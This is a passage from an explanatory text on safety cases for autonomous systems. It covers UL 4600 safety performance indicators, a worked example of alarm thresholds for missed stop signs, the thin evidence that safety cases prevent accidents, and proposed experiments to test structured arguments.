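A safety case can also specify in advance which results would show that it is wrong. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, uses safety performance indicators for this. Each indicator links a claim in the safety case to a measurement and a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is no longer valid and the manufacturer has to find out why.

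Suppose the claim in the stop-sign case is at most one missed sign per 1,000 miles, and a fleet drives 10,000 miles a day. At the permitted rate, the fleet would miss an average of ten signs a day. An alarm threshold of 20 missed signs a day would give a false alarm on about one day in 300. If the true rate doubled, the fleet would reach the threshold on about half of all days, so the manufacturer would probably know within a few days.

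The manufacturer can count a missed road sign only if something else detects it. If the fleet compares its detections with a map, a roadworks sign missing from both will not be counted. Indicators based on deaths respond far too slowly, so manufacturers need earlier warnings, such as hard braking or late detections. These warnings protect people only if the manufacturer has decided beforehand what it will restrict or switch off when a safety claim fails.

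### Do safety cases make systems safer?

There is very little direct evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Any later improvement is hard to attribute to safety cases, because the industry also got a new regulator and new engineering rules in the same period. The Nimrod accident is also weak evidence against them, because it involved only one bad safety case. Nobody can calculate the net effect without knowing how many accidents good safety cases prevented.

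For learned components, the published work mostly shows that people can build safety arguments. Hawkins calls the argument for the detector "compelling", but his example illustrates a single pass through the process, and he does not compare the detector with one developed without a safety case. Lee and colleagues apply their templates to a government system that evaluates tenders, so their example provides little evidence about preventing injuries.

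Researchers could test part of the benefit of a structured argument without waiting for accidents. They could plant flaws in a system's design, give some assessors a structured argument and others the same evidence in ordinary reports, and count how many flaws each group finds. To test Leveson's objection, they could give a third group the same evidence and ask it to show that the system is unsafe.
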